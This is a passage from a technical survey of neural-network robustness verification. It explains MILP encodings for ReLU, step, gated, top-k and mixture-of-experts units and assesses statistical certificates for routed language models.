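Every combination of choices gives a valid inequality. When a = 0, the output is zero and neither term can be negative. When a = 1, the output is b plus the sum of the w_i·x_i, and each term is at least w_i·x_i. Choosing the first term for every input gives back y ≤ z − l·(1 − a), choosing the second for every input gives back y ≤ u·a, and mixing the two gives new inequalities.

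For z2 = x1 + x2 − 1, choosing the first term for x1 and the second for x2 gives r2 ≤ x1 − 0.5. With this inequality the margin satisfies

m ≥ (x1 − x2) − (x1 − 0.5) + 0.25 = 0.75 − x2 ≥ 0.25.

The linear relaxation now proves robustness on its own, and the solver does not have to split on a at all.

A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ such inequalities, far too many to list in advance, so the solver can add them as needed. It solves the relaxation, picks the smaller of the two terms for each input at the current solution, and adds the resulting inequality if the solution violates it. Picking the terms takes one pass over the inputs. Anderson and colleagues proved that the full family of inequalities describes the convex hull of one ReLU over a box of inputs. The family does not capture relations between units, so the relaxation of a deep network normally still has a gap.

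### Other continuous units

Other piecewise-linear activations need only small changes. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a small slope α instead of setting them to zero, and its four inequalities reduce to those above when α = 0. Soft thresholding moves z towards zero by λ and outputs zero when z is within λ of zero. Soft thresholding and hard tanh (also called saturated linear) each have three pieces and are differences of two ReLUs, so the user can encode each ReLU separately and omit any piece outside the range of z.

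A maximum of n inputs has n pieces. Max-pooling computes one over neighbouring signals, and a maxout unit computes one over several weighted sums. Tjeng and colleagues give each input a 0/1 variable a_i and require exactly one of these to be 1. They write y ≥ x_i for every input, together with

y ≤ x_i + (1 − a_i)·(U_i − l_i),

where U_i is the largest upper limit among the other inputs. If a_i = 1, then y equals x_i, and no other input can be larger. If a_i = 0, the right-hand side is at least U_i, which y cannot exceed because some other input is the maximum.

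The encoding omits inputs that can never be the maximum. Suppose a max-pooling unit has three inputs with ranges [0, 2], [1, 3] and [−1, 0.5]. The third input is at most 0.5, which is below the second's minimum of 1, so the encoding omits the third. The upper bounds on y from the other two are y ≤ x1 + 3·(1 − a1) and y ≤ x2 + (1 − a2).

Bunel and colleagues convert max-pooling into linear layers and ReLUs, for example through max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). They also use a maximum unit to combine the margins against all competing classes into a single output, since the smallest margin is minus the maximum of the negated margins.

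The table gives the constraints for each unit. Each ReLU in the hard tanh and soft thresholding rows stands for its own four inequalities.

| Unit | Pieces | 0/1 variables | Constraints | Where two pieces meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | y ≥ 0; y ≥ z; y ≤ u·a; y ≤ z − l·(1 − a) | Both give 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | 2 | 1 | y ≥ αz; y ≥ z; y ≤ αz + (1 − α)·u·a; y ≤ z − (1 − α)·l·(1 − a) | Both give 0 |
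| Hard tanh | 3 | 2 | y = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1 | Both give the same value |
| Soft thresholding | 3 | 2 | y = ReLU(z − λ) − ReLU(−z − λ) | Both give 0 |
| Maximum, maxout | n | n | y ≥ x_i; y ≤ x_i + (1 − a_i)·(U_i − l_i); the a_i sum to 1 | Any of the largest inputs may have a_i = 1 |
| Step from 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 | l·(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a; y = a | Depends on the network's rule at z = 0 |
| Staircase with κ levels | κ | κ | One β_i is 1; v_(i−1) ≤ z ≤ v_i for that i; y = γ_i | Depends on the rule at each threshold |

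### Steps, staircases and ties

A sign unit outputs −1 or 1, which is 2a − 1 in the notation of the step row. A staircase has κ flat levels, as in networks that round their activations to a few values. The thresholds are v_0 to v_κ, and the unit outputs γ_i between v_(i−1) and v_i. Two linear constraints express the range condition that z lies between the sum of the β_i·v_(i−1) and the sum of the β_i·v_i. Staircases can also bound a smooth activation such as the sigmoid from above and below.

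Step functions are discontinuous, so encoding them exactly requires strict inequalities. Suppose a step function outputs a = 1 when z ≥ 0 and a = 0 when z < 0. MILP solvers accept only non-strict inequalities, and if z ≤ 0 replaces z < 0, both outputs are possible at z = 0. This slightly relaxes the encoding, so a proof of robustness is still valid, but a counterexample may be false.

A step unit might have pre-activation x1 + x2 − 2 and output 1 only when this is positive. On the example box, the pre-activation is zero at the corner (1.5, 0.5) and negative everywhere else, so the real unit never outputs 1. The encoding, however, allows an output of 1 at that corner. If the margin were 0.5 minus this output, the solver would report a counterexample with margin −0.5, although the real network has margin 0.5 everywhere in the box. Running the network on the reported input would show the error.

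In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) set aside inputs that lie exactly on a boundary because in ordinary networks they have measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen input would almost never be one of them. That is weak reassurance here because the minimum of a linear objective often lies exactly on a boundary, so a solver is much more likely to reach such an input than random sampling is.

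Another option is to leave a small gap by requiring z ≤ −τ when a = 0. This excludes all inputs with z between −τ and 0, which can hide a real counterexample. It is safe only if z cannot fall in the gap, which the user can guarantee when the weights and signals are whole numbers.

### Big-M, convex-hull and logarithmic encodings

Li and colleagues compare four ways to select the active piece of an activation with many pieces. Three of them use one 0/1 variable β_i per piece and require exactly one β_i to equal 1.

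The big-M version introduces a variable for each product β_i·z and links it to z with inequalities that contain the bounds l and u. It needs 4κ + 3 constraints for a unit with κ pieces, and its relaxation is loose when the bounds are loose.

The multiple-choice version splits z into κ parts, one per piece. Part i must lie between β_i·v_(i−1) and β_i·v_i, so every part except the selected one is zero. The output is the sum over all pieces i of slope i times part i, plus intercept i times β_i. This formulation needs no big-M constants, and its relaxation is the convex hull of the activation's graph.

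Hard tanh with z between −2 and 2 illustrates the difference. At z = 0 the true output is 0. The encoding with two ReLUs allows a relaxed output of up to 0.5, because it relaxes each ReLU separately. The multiple-choice encoding allows at most 1/3, by putting weight 1/3 on (−2, −1) and 2/3 on (1, 1).

In the remaining two versions, z is a weighted average of the breakpoints v_0 to v_κ, with non-negative weights λ_0 to λ_κ that sum to 1, and y is the same weighted average of the activation's values at those breakpoints. The point (z, y) lies on the activation's graph if the only non-zero weights are a single weight or two neighbouring ones. One version enforces this with κ variables β_i. The logarithmic version, which Li and colleagues take from Vielma, Ahmed and Nemhauser, gives each piece a binary code and needs only one 0/1 variable per digit of the code.

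For an activation with four pieces, two digits are enough. The pieces, from left to right, get the codes 00, 01, 11 and 10. This is a Gray code, in which neighbouring codes differ in one digit. With g1 and g2 for the two digits, four inequalities select the piece:

- λ3 + λ4 ≤ g1
- λ0 + λ1 ≤ 1 − g1
- λ2 ≤ g2
- λ0 + λ4 ≤ 1 − g2

For the code 11, the second inequality makes λ0 and λ1 zero and the fourth makes λ4 zero. Only λ2 and λ3 remain, which are the two ends of the third piece. The other codes work in the same way:

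| g1, g2 | Weights that may be non-zero | Piece |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | λ0, λ1 | First |
| 0, 1 | λ1, λ2 | Second |
| 1, 1 | λ2, λ3 | Third |
| 1, 0 | λ3, λ4 | Fourth |

If the breakpoints are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the value z = 0.5 has the code 11 and λ2 = λ3 = 0.5.

Ordinary binary numbering would not work. With the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, the second and third pieces share the breakpoint v_2 but differ in both digits, so neither digit alone could exclude λ2. Under the code 00, λ0, λ1 and λ2 could then all be nonzero, which allows points off the graph.

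Knowing the range of z shortens the codes further. If z can only fall in the second or third piece, g2 is always 1 and only g1 can vary.

Li and colleagues applied the logarithmic encoding to an MNIST network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLUs, and 10 outputs. It needed half as many 0/1 variables as the multiple-choice encoding (96 instead of 192) and 56.3% fewer linear constraints (596 instead of 1,364), but slightly more continuous variables (1,284 instead of 1,188).

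The halving is little evidence of a saving for ReLU networks in general, because the baseline uses two 0/1 variables for every ReLU. The four inequalities above need one per ReLU, which also gives a total of 96, or fewer once the stable units are removed. The saving is real for units with many pieces. In a sigmoid network that Li and colleagues enclosed with 64-level staircases, the number of 0/1 variables fell from 3,072 to 288, but the number of continuous variables rose from 112 to 3,184 and the number of constraints from 250 to 826.

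These figures count variables and constraints, not running time, and fewer 0/1 variables do not guarantee a faster search. In the four-piece example, when a branch-and-bound solver sets g2 = 0, the first and last pieces remain, and their convex hull can be nearly as large as that of the whole graph.

The number of 0/1 variables matters most on Ising machines, special-purpose hardware that searches over binary variables and can represent only a limited number of them. Seven of the nine authors on Li and colleagues' paper work at Beijing QBoson Quantum Technology, which makes Ising machines, so they have a commercial interest in the hardware. Li and colleagues' proof of exactness covers only the mathematical encoding when it is solved to a true optimum. Translating the whole problem for an Ising machine requires rounding the continuous variables, and the machine may return a solution that is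 not optimal. They therefore treat agreement with an exact solver in that setting as a result about only the networks they tested.

### Binarized networks

Big-M constraints are at their weakest in binarized networks, where every hidden unit is a sign function and every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, study this case. The whole-number weights solve the problem of ties. A unit that adds 100 signals of −1 or 1 with weights of −1 or 1 and no bias always gets an even number s. If zero counts as "on", then "on" means s ≥ 0 and "off" means s ≤ −2, with nothing in between. The exact encoding is

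−100·(1 − a) ≤ s ≤ 100·a − 2·(1 − a).

The relaxation of these constraints is very loose. It allows a to be as high as 0.98 at s = −2, where the unit is off, and as low as 0.02 at s = 0, where the unit is on. The looseness gets worse in the next layer. If every a in one layer is 0.5, every signal 2a − 1 is zero, so every sum in the next layer is also zero. Those units can again take almost any value, so the input barely constrains the output.

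The first of Kim and Luedtke's two improvements is to handle all the competing classes in a single problem. Earlier integer-programming work solved a separate problem for each class, nine in all for MNIST. In the single problem, a 0/1 variable c_t selects competing class t, and exactly one c_t is 1. The score difference then contains products of c_t with the last hidden layer's outputs x_i. Kim and Luedtke replace each product with a 0/1 variable p_ti and require that p_ti ≤ c_t and that, for each i, the p_ti add up to x_i over all t. This makes p_ti equal to x_i for the selected class and zero for every other class. On nine MNIST networks, solving the single problem was between about 3 and 6.5 times as fast as solving the nine separate ones.

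The second improvement tightens the relaxation one layer at a time. For each unit, the method computes the largest and smallest sum that the previous layer allows. If the sum cannot cross the threshold, the unit's output is constant, and the method fixes its variable. It then takes pairs of units in the same layer, assumes that one is on or off, and maximises or minimises the other's sum. If the two units can never be on together, the method adds the inequality x_i + x_k ≤ 1. If at least one must be on, it adds x_i + x_k ≥ 1, and if unit i can be on only when unit k is, it adds x_i ≤ x_k. These inequalities narrow the set of signals that can reach the next layer, where the method repeats the process.

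Each of these checks is an integer program, but an easy one, because it involves a single layer and no big-M constraints. To save time, the method runs the network on sample inputs and skips any inequality that a sample violates. It stops looking for pairs in a layer after 100 failures in a row.

Kim and Luedtke compared the variants on 445 instances, with a limit of one hour per instance. All variants in the table use the single problem for all classes. The times are geometric means, adjusted to limit the influence of very short runs.

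| Variant | Verification time | Instances solved | Mean number of branch-and-bound cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional constraints | 211.7 s | 376 | 9,228 |
| Convex-hull inequalities for single units | 258.9 s | 370 | 9,501 |
| Fixed variables | 40.6 s | 388 | 78 |
| Fixed variables and pairs | 25.5 s | 431 | 7.3 |

Deriving the fixed variables and pair inequalities took 15.2 seconds on average. Even if the 25.5 seconds does not include that time, the method is still about five times as fast as the version without additional constraints. The pair inequalities helped mainly in the deeper and wider networks.

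The convex-hull inequalities for sign units correspond to those that Anderson and colleagues derived for ReLU, and here they made the solver slightly slower. In the example network, one such inequality closed the whole gap because only one unit was unstable. In the binarized networks, the relaxation seems to be loose mostly because it allows combinations of signals that the layers cannot produce together, and constraints on individual units do not exclude those combinations.

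The method can still handle only small radii. For the largest network, with hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 units, Kim and Luedtke measured perturbations by the total change over all 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. On average, the largest total they could certify within the time limit rose from 0.64 with nine separate problems to 3.88 with both improvements. When they instead limited the change in each pixel, as in the box used here, the averages for a smaller network were 0.018 and 0.032, or about 5 and 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Both comparisons used ten images per network.

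## Encoding gates and masks that switch with the input

A ReLU multiplies a signal by a gate. In ReLU(z) = 1[z ≥ 0]·z, the gate 1[z ≥ 0] is 1 when z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum z is the signal and also controls the gate, so the gate switches where the signal is zero and the output never jumps.

Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, gave the gate and the linear part separate weights. Their gated linear unit (GaLU) computes a gate pre-activation g and a signal v, both weighted sums of the inputs, and outputs 1[g ≥ 0]·v. The output can jump when g crosses zero because v can be nonzero there. A GaLU can still be encoded exactly, but the encoding needs more inequalities than a ReLU's, and the verification result can depend on how the network handles g = 0.

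### Networks that separate gates from signals

Gradient descent cannot train the gate weights of a GaLU, because a small change in them almost never changes the output. Fiat and colleagues therefore drew the gate weights at random and trained only the signal weights. These random gates still open and close with the input, so they are no easier for a verifier to handle than trained gates.

*Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units using Duality* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2021) describes two deeper designs. A deep gated network consists of two networks with the same layout. The weight network computes the scores using GaLUs. The gating network is an ordinary ReLU network, and each of its units controls the gate of the matching GaLU in the weight network. A deep linearly gated network (DLGN) removes the ReLUs from the gating network, so the gate pre-activations in every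 layer are linear functions of the input.

Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, define the DLGN layer by layer. Starting from η_0 = h_0 = x, layer ℓ computes

- η_ℓ = W_ℓ·η_(ℓ−1), the gate pre-activations
- h_ℓ = 1[η_ℓ ≥ 0]·(U_ℓ·h_(ℓ−1)), the gated signals, with the gates applied element by element

and a last matrix turns the final signals into scores. Biases add a constant to each sum. In a common variant the weight network receives a vector of ones instead of x, so the input reaches the scores only through the gates.

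The linear gates lower accuracy somewhat on larger networks. Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, tested the variant with constant input on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image sets. With the layout of VGG, a standard convolutional network, the DLGN reached 87.0% and 61.5%, compared with 93.6% and 73.4% for the ReLU version. Adding max-pooling to the gating network raised the DLGN's accuracy to 92.1% and 69.1% but made the gates nonlinear in the input. On a smaller five-layer network, Yadav and colleagues found no loss on CIFAR-10 (73.2% for the DLGN and 72.2% for ReLU).

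To train the gates, Lakshminarayanan and Singh replace the hard gate with the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−βg)), which approaches a step as β grows. A network that keeps these smooth gates after training belongs to the exponential class, and a proof about the hard-gate version does not cover it. The user has to either switch to hard gates, measure the accuracy again and verify the resulting network, or bound the smooth gates with the methods in the next section.

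### Encoding the product of a gate and a signal

A fixed mask adds no variables or constraints to the encoding. If an entry is always 0, the encoding omits that signal, and if it is always 1, the signal passes unchanged. Both cases are linear, and a mask with many zeros makes the problem smaller. A gate that can change within the perturbation set needs a 0/1 variable δ and an exact description of the product p = δ·v.

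Suppose the signal v lies between l and u. When the gate is open, p is the whole signal and nothing is blocked. When it is closed, p is zero and the blocked part, v − p, is the whole signal. Each part must therefore lie between l and u when it is present and must vanish when it is not:

- p ≥ l·δ
- p ≤ u·δ
- v − p ≥ l·(1 − δ)
- v − p ≤ u·(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the inequalities on p force p = 0, and the other two only repeat that v lies in its range. If δ = 1, the inequalities on v − p force p = v, and the other two are again redundant. So for every v in its range, the inequalities hold exactly when p = δv, whatever the signs of l and u.

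Two more inequalities tie δ to the gate's own pre-activation g, which ranges from a negative l_g to a positive u_g:

- g ≥ l_g·(1 − δ)
- g ≤ u_g·δ

With δ = 1 these require g ≥ 0, and with δ = 0 they require g ≤ 0. A switching gate therefore takes one 0/1 variable and six inequalities.

The four ReLU inequalities are a special case. The signal z lies between 0 and u when a ReLU gate is open, and between l and 0 when it is closed. Using these narrower ranges for the passed and blocked parts gives 0 ≤ p ≤ u·δ and l·(1 − δ) ≤ z − p ≤ 0, which are the inequalities that *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) lists for ReLU. These inequalities already imply the right sign for z, so the two extra constraints are unnecessary. The verifier can tighten the encoding of other gates in the same way, by bounding v separately for g ≥ 0 and g ≤ 0 and using the first range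 for the passed part and the second for the blocked part.

In a deep gated network, every unit of the gating network is a ReLU and already has a 0/1 variable. The matching GaLU can reuse that variable as its δ, so the weight network adds four inequalities per unstable gate but no new variables.

Now replace ReLU(z2) in the example network by a gated signal and change the constant to 0.75:

m = ReLU(z1) − 1[z2 ≥ 0]·x1 + 0.75

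As before, ReLU(z1) equals x1 − x2 on the box. If the gate is closed, m = x1 − x2 + 0.75, which is at least 0.75. If it is open, x1 cancels and m = 0.75 − x2, which is at least 0.25. The gate is open along the whole edge x2 = 0.5, so the true minimum is 0.25.

Interval arithmetic gives 0 − 1.5 + 0.75 = −0.75 and proves nothing. The linear relaxation does much better. The signal x1 is at least 0.5, so the third inequality gives p ≤ x1 − 0.5·(1 − δ), and therefore

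m ≥ (x1 − x2) − x1 + 0.5·(1 − δ) + 0.75 = 0.75 − x2 + 0.5·(1 − δ) ≥ 0.25.

The relaxation reaches the true minimum, so the solver never has to split on the gate. This is because x1 appears both in the gated signal and elsewhere in the margin, and the inequalities preserve the relation between the two.

Relaxed gates are often much looser than this. For a pre-activation between −1 and 1, the relaxation allows δ to be as high as 0.5 at g = −0.5, so half the signal can pass even though the real gate is closed. At g = 0, δ can take any value from 0 to 1. The four product inequalities are the tightest linear ones given only the range of v, so the looseness comes from the link between δ and g and from relations between units.

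### When the gate's pre-activation is exactly zero

Suppose the example network instead has the margin

m = ReLU(z1) − 1[x2 ≥ 0.5]·x1 + 0.25.

In the box, x2 is at most 0.5, so the gate opens only on the edge x2 = 0.5. On that edge m = x1 − 0.5 − x1 + 0.25 = −0.25, so the network is not robust. Changing the gate to 1[x2 > 0.5] makes the network robust, because the gate then never opens and m = x1 − x2 + 0.25 is at least 0.25 everywhere in the box.

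Published definitions differ on whether the gate is open at zero. Yadav and colleagues open it, whereas Lakshminarayanan and Singh keep it closed. The user therefore has to check which comparison the network's code uses.

The six inequalities contain only ≤ and ≥, so they permit both gate states at g = 0 and return −0.25 for both versions.

As with step functions, a "robust" verdict remains valid, but a counterexample must be checked. If the solver returns (1, 0.5), running the first network on that input gives a margin of −0.25, which confirms the counterexample. Running the second network gives 0.75, so the counterexample is false. A failed check doesn't prove robustness, since a real counterexample may exist elsewhere in the box.

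The verifier next looks for allowed inputs close to the reported one that put all gates in the states the solver chose. The margin changes continuously while the gates keep their states, so a negative margin at the tie means some of those neighbours are real counterexamples. In the second network, no such neighbour exists at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.51, x2 can reach 0.51, which opens the gate and gives a margin of −0.26. If there are no such neighbours, the verifier must exclude the impossible state and continue, for example with an SMT solver, which accepts strict inequalities. If it can't do this, the run ends unfinished.

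Shortcuts from ReLU verification can also cause a wrong proof when applied to gates. A verifier can set a ReLU's output to zero if its pre-activation has an upper limit of zero, but it can treat a gate that opens at zero as closed only if the upper limit is strictly negative. In the first network above, the gate pre-activation x2 − 0.5 has an upper limit of exactly zero. A verifier that applied the ReLU rule would remove the gate, find a minimum of 0.25 and declare the network robust when it is vulnerable.

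Ordinary ReLU networks avoid these difficulties because they are continuous. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks*, deliberately include the boundary in the pieces on both sides, which is safe because both pieces give the same value there. With hard gates, the boundary case also covers more than a single value of g, because MILP solvers tolerate tiny constraint violations and so permit both states in a thin band around zero.

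### What linear gates make easier

The DLGN has two advantages over a ReLU network for a verifier. Both follow from its definition in a few steps, though neither appears to have been published for DLGNs.

The range of every gate is exact. Multiplying the gating matrices together turns the pre-activation of any gate, at any depth, into a single linear function g = w·x + b. On a box with centre x0 and radius ε, each coordinate can raise g by at most ε times the size of its weight, and a corner of the box attains all these increases at once. The range is therefore exactly

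w·x0 + b ± ε·‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A gate is unstable only if zero lies in this range.

The verifier has to multiply the gating layers' matrices before it computes bounds. Suppose one gating layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and a gate in the next layer adds them and subtracts 0.5. On the example box, both expressions range over [0, 2], so layer-by-layer interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 3.5] and classifies the gate as unstable. The merged function, 2·x1 − 0.5, ranges over [0.5, 2.5], so the gate is always open.

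In *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025) used the same merging to study attacks. They trained DLGNs with four layers of 128 gates on MNIST and counted how often an attack with ε = 0.3 flipped each gate. Adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, reduced the number of flips. These counts can miss gates that a different attack would flip, whereas the formula finds every gate that can flip. Rao and colleagues also measured each input's distance from each gate's boundary by dividing |g| by the Euclidean length of w. For a box, the relevant distance is |g|/‖w‖₁, because the gate can flip only if this is at most ε.

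Signal ranges can be inexact even when gate ranges are exact, because signals still pass through unstable gates. For example, a signal between 2 and 3 has range [0, 3] after such a gate. The constants l and u in the product inequalities therefore become looser with depth, as they do in a ReLU network. The variant with constant input partly avoids this because its first-layer signals are fixed numbers c, so the product δ·c is already linear.

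The other advantage concerns the number of gate patterns that can occur. Each gate's boundary is a hyperplane in the input space, which is a point with one input and a line with two. Together the boundaries divide the space into regions, and within each region no gate changes and the margin is linear.

With two inputs, the first line makes two regions. Each further line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the k-th line crosses at most k − 1 others and splits at most k regions. Twenty lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions, although 20 gates have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 conceivable patterns. For n gates and d inputs the limit is

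C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n gates. Patterns that occur only on a boundary do not break the limit: a tiny shift of all the thresholds would give each of them a region of its own.

| Inputs | Most patterns that 20 linear gates can produce |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 211 |
| 5 | 21,700 |
| 10 | 616,666 |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 |

For a fixed number of inputs, an exact verifier can therefore list all the regions and solve one linear program in each. The number of programs is polynomial in the number of gates, with an exponent that does not depend on depth. ReLU networks have no such guarantee, since verifying them is NP-complete even with a single input and four units per layer. Li and colleagues prove a polynomial bound on the number of iterations their own solver needs for networks with piecewise activations, but the exponent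 includes the number of layers times the number of inputs. A DLGN avoids this dependence on depth because the boundary of a later gate does not bend where earlier gates switch.

The gain disappears when there are at least as many inputs as gates. The networks of Rao and colleagues have 512 gates and 784 inputs, so the formula allows all 2⁵¹² patterns. Only unstable gates add patterns, but for an image there can still be too many patterns to list. The result is more useful for networks with few inputs, such as small controllers.

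On image networks, linear gates still help with pruning. Each gate state the solver chooses imposes a linear inequality on the input alone, so a small linear program without the signal variables can check whether any allowed input satisfies all the choices made so far. In the variant with constant input, the gate pattern also fixes the margin, so verification only has to determine whether any allowed input produces a pattern with a zero or negative margin.

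Yadav and colleagues prefer to describe these networks by paths, each of which runs through one unit per layer and is active when all its gates are open. The inputs that activate a path form one convex region in a DLGN, but may not in a ReLU network. They give an example of a ReLU path that is active on [0.5, 1.5] and again on [2.5, 3.5]. There are far too many paths to encode individually. Four layers of 128 gates contain 128⁴, or about 268 million, sequences of gates, whereas the layer-by-layer encoding needs at most 512 variables and 3,072 inequalities for the gates.

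No published work appears to have verified a DLGN exactly. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues listed adversarial attacks as future work in 2022, and the study by Rao and colleagues is empirical.

### Top-k masks

Researchers have used top-k masks, which keep only a layer's k largest signals, to defend against attacks under the name k-winners-take-all. Each mask entry depends on all the signals, and comparing every pair would take 190 comparisons for 20 signals. A threshold variable t reduces this to two inequalities per signal.

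Let signal v_i lie between l_i and u_i, with mask entry δ_i. The encoding requires the δ_i to sum to k and every kept signal to be at least t, with every dropped signal at most t:

- v_i ≥ t − (t_max − l_i)·(1 − δ_i)
- v_i ≤ t + (u_i − t_min)·δ_i

The k-th largest signal is always a valid choice for t. It lies between the k-th largest lower limit and the k-th largest upper limit, so we use these as t_min and t_max. The first inequality becomes v_i ≥ t when δ_i = 1, and the second becomes v_i ≤ t when δ_i = 0. In each case the other inequality holds automatically. The four product inequalities then make the output equal to δ_i·v_i.

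Bounds often settle many of the entries in advance. A signal is always kept if at most k − 1 others have upper limits that reach its lower limit. It is always dropped if at least k others have lower limits above its upper limit. Suppose k = 2 and the ranges are as follows:

| Signal | Range | Mask entry |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | [3, 5] | Always 1, since only v2 can reach 3 |
| v2 | [1, 4] | Undecided |
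| v3 | [0, 2] | Undecided |
| v4 | [−1, 0.5] | Always 0, since v1 and v2 both exceed 0.5 |

Exactly one of v2 and v3 takes the remaining place, so δ2 + δ3 = 1 and one 0/1 variable is enough. These tests must run before the solver because otherwise t_max − l_i or u_i − t_min could be negative for a settled signal, which would make the constraints wrong.

If two signals tie for the last place, the encoding permits either choice. The choice can change the output because the next layer multiplies the two signals by different weights. If both signals equal 3 and their weights in the margin are 1 and −1, the choice changes the margin by 6. Software usually breaks such ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the lower index, so, as with a single gate, the user has to run any counterexample on the network to confirm it.

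### Expert routing

A mixture of experts applies a top-k mask to whole subnetworks. A small router scores each expert for the current input, and the layer sums the experts' outputs, weighted according to the scores. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* distinguishes dense gating, which uses every expert, from sparse gating, which uses only the k highest-scoring ones. The experts in this 2025 paper are ReLU networks.

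Much of a sparse layer can be encoded exactly. The router's scores are usually linear in the layer's input, the selection is a top-k mask, and the ReLU experts need only the constraints from the previous section. Routers often apply a softmax before selecting, but softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the encoding can select experts using the raw scores.

The softmax weights remain to be encoded. With k = 1 and weights rescaled to sum to 1, the chosen expert has weight 1 and the whole layer is piecewise linear. With k = 2, the weight of one chosen expert is σ(s1 − s2), the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores. This weight multiplies an output that also varies with the input, so the product has no exact linear encoding. If the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.6, the weight lies between 0.450 and 0.646, and the verifier has to relax the product within those limits.

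When the mixture is the last layer, it may be possible to prove robustness without using the mixture weights. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the mixture's margin is a weighted average of the chosen experts' individual margins. It is positive whenever each expert has a positive margin on every input for which it can be chosen. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because one expert's positive margin can outweigh another's negative margin.

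Sparse routing saves much less work for a verifier than for the running network. The network evaluates k experts per input, while the encoding must contain every expert that some allowed input can select. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026), which analyzes how much training data such models need, makes the related point that routing activates every expert somewhere in the input space. On a small perturbation set, however, bounds on the routing scores may exclude most experts.

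No published work appears to have verified expert routing exactly. Size alone currently rules it out for large language models. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B has 24 routed layers with 60 experts each, so a full encoding would need up to 1,440 mask variables for each token (word fragment), in addition to the variables for the experts and the rest of the model.

### Statistical certificates for routed language models

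*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact proof with a statistical one. The perturbation set contains every text that differs from the original in at most d words. The method builds on randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many copies of the text, each with randomly chosen words masked out, and takes the most frequent class. The certificate therefore covers this majority vote, and an ordinary run of the model may behave differently.

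Existing smoothing methods take no account of routing. Wang and colleagues found that in two of their models the perturbations changed the selected experts for more than half of the tokens. CertMoE therefore works in two stages:

1. **Routing.** For each layer, the method counts how many tokens select each expert and keeps the top K. It repeats this on masked copies and ranks the experts by how often they make the top K. The highest-ranked Z experts form a pool, and the method tests whether the top K for any allowed text would stay inside it.
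2. **Classification.** The method restricts every layer to its pool and tests whether the majority class of the restricted model would stay the same.

The certified number of word changes is the smallest that any of these tests supports. If each of the L layers has a failure probability of at most α and the classification test has a failure probability of at most δ (here a probability, not a gate), the combined guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − Lα − δ. Wang and colleagues set both Lα and δ to 0.05, which gives their stated probability of 0.90.

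They tested 100 texts from each of two datasets and attacked the certified ones with three standard programs. An attack violates a certificate if it changes the majority class within the certified number of word changes. The table shows the results on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, with RanMASK, an earlier smoothing method, as the base.

| Model | Certified, RanMASK alone | Violated | Certified, with CertMoE | Violated |
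|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 94% | 33.0% | 64% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89% | 39.3% | 44% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE-Instruct | 94% | 36.2% | 38% | 0% |

CertMoE certifies fewer texts and far fewer of its certificates fail, but it takes about twice as long to run. Part of the improvement may come from smaller certified changes, which leave the attacks fewer options. The zero for Phi is based on 38 certificates, so it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 7.6%, and attacks can find only some of the violations. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the benefit varied widely between models when the base method was SelfDenoise, which rewrites the masked text before classifying it. The violation rate fell from 20.2% to 0% for Phi, from 13.9% to 11.1% for DeepSeek, and only from 17.9% to 17.3% for Qwen, which is well above the 10% that the guarantee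 allows.

The guarantee has weak points in its routing test, which requires the K chosen experts to lead all experts outside the pool by more than 2βΔ. An expert's score is the share of masked copies routed to it. Δ is the probability that a copy keeps at least one changed word, and β is the largest probability that such a copy is routed to the expert, for the original or the altered text. Wang and colleagues mask 20% of the words, so a single changed word gives Δ = 0.8 and a required lead of 1.6β. If 95% of all copies are routed to an expert, then at least 93.75% of the copies that keep the changed word must be too. The required lead would then be at least 1.5, but no lead can exceed 1. The reported certificates therefore seem to depend on much lower values of β. Wang and colleagues estimate β by sampling and do not prove an upper limit for every altered text.

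The restricted model's output may differ from the full model's even when the routing test succeeds. The test concerns the experts that are most popular across the whole text, but the model chooses experts separately for each token. It can route a token to an expert that few other tokens use and that is therefore outside the pool, in which case the restricted model substitutes a different expert.

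The experiments with different pool sizes support these doubts. For Qwen on SST-2, requiring exactly the same experts certified no texts. A pool of 12 of the 60 experts gave the 6.3% violation rate in the table, but pools of 24, 36 and 48 gave 44.9%, 48.2% and 40.9%, all worse than RanMASK alone. A valid 0.90 guarantee should hold for every pool size fixed in advance. The low rate at 12 experts therefore looks like it came from choosing a good setting on validation data. A CertMoE certificate is better read as a measured reliability under particular attacks than as a proof.

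## Bounding smooth activations and products by splitting

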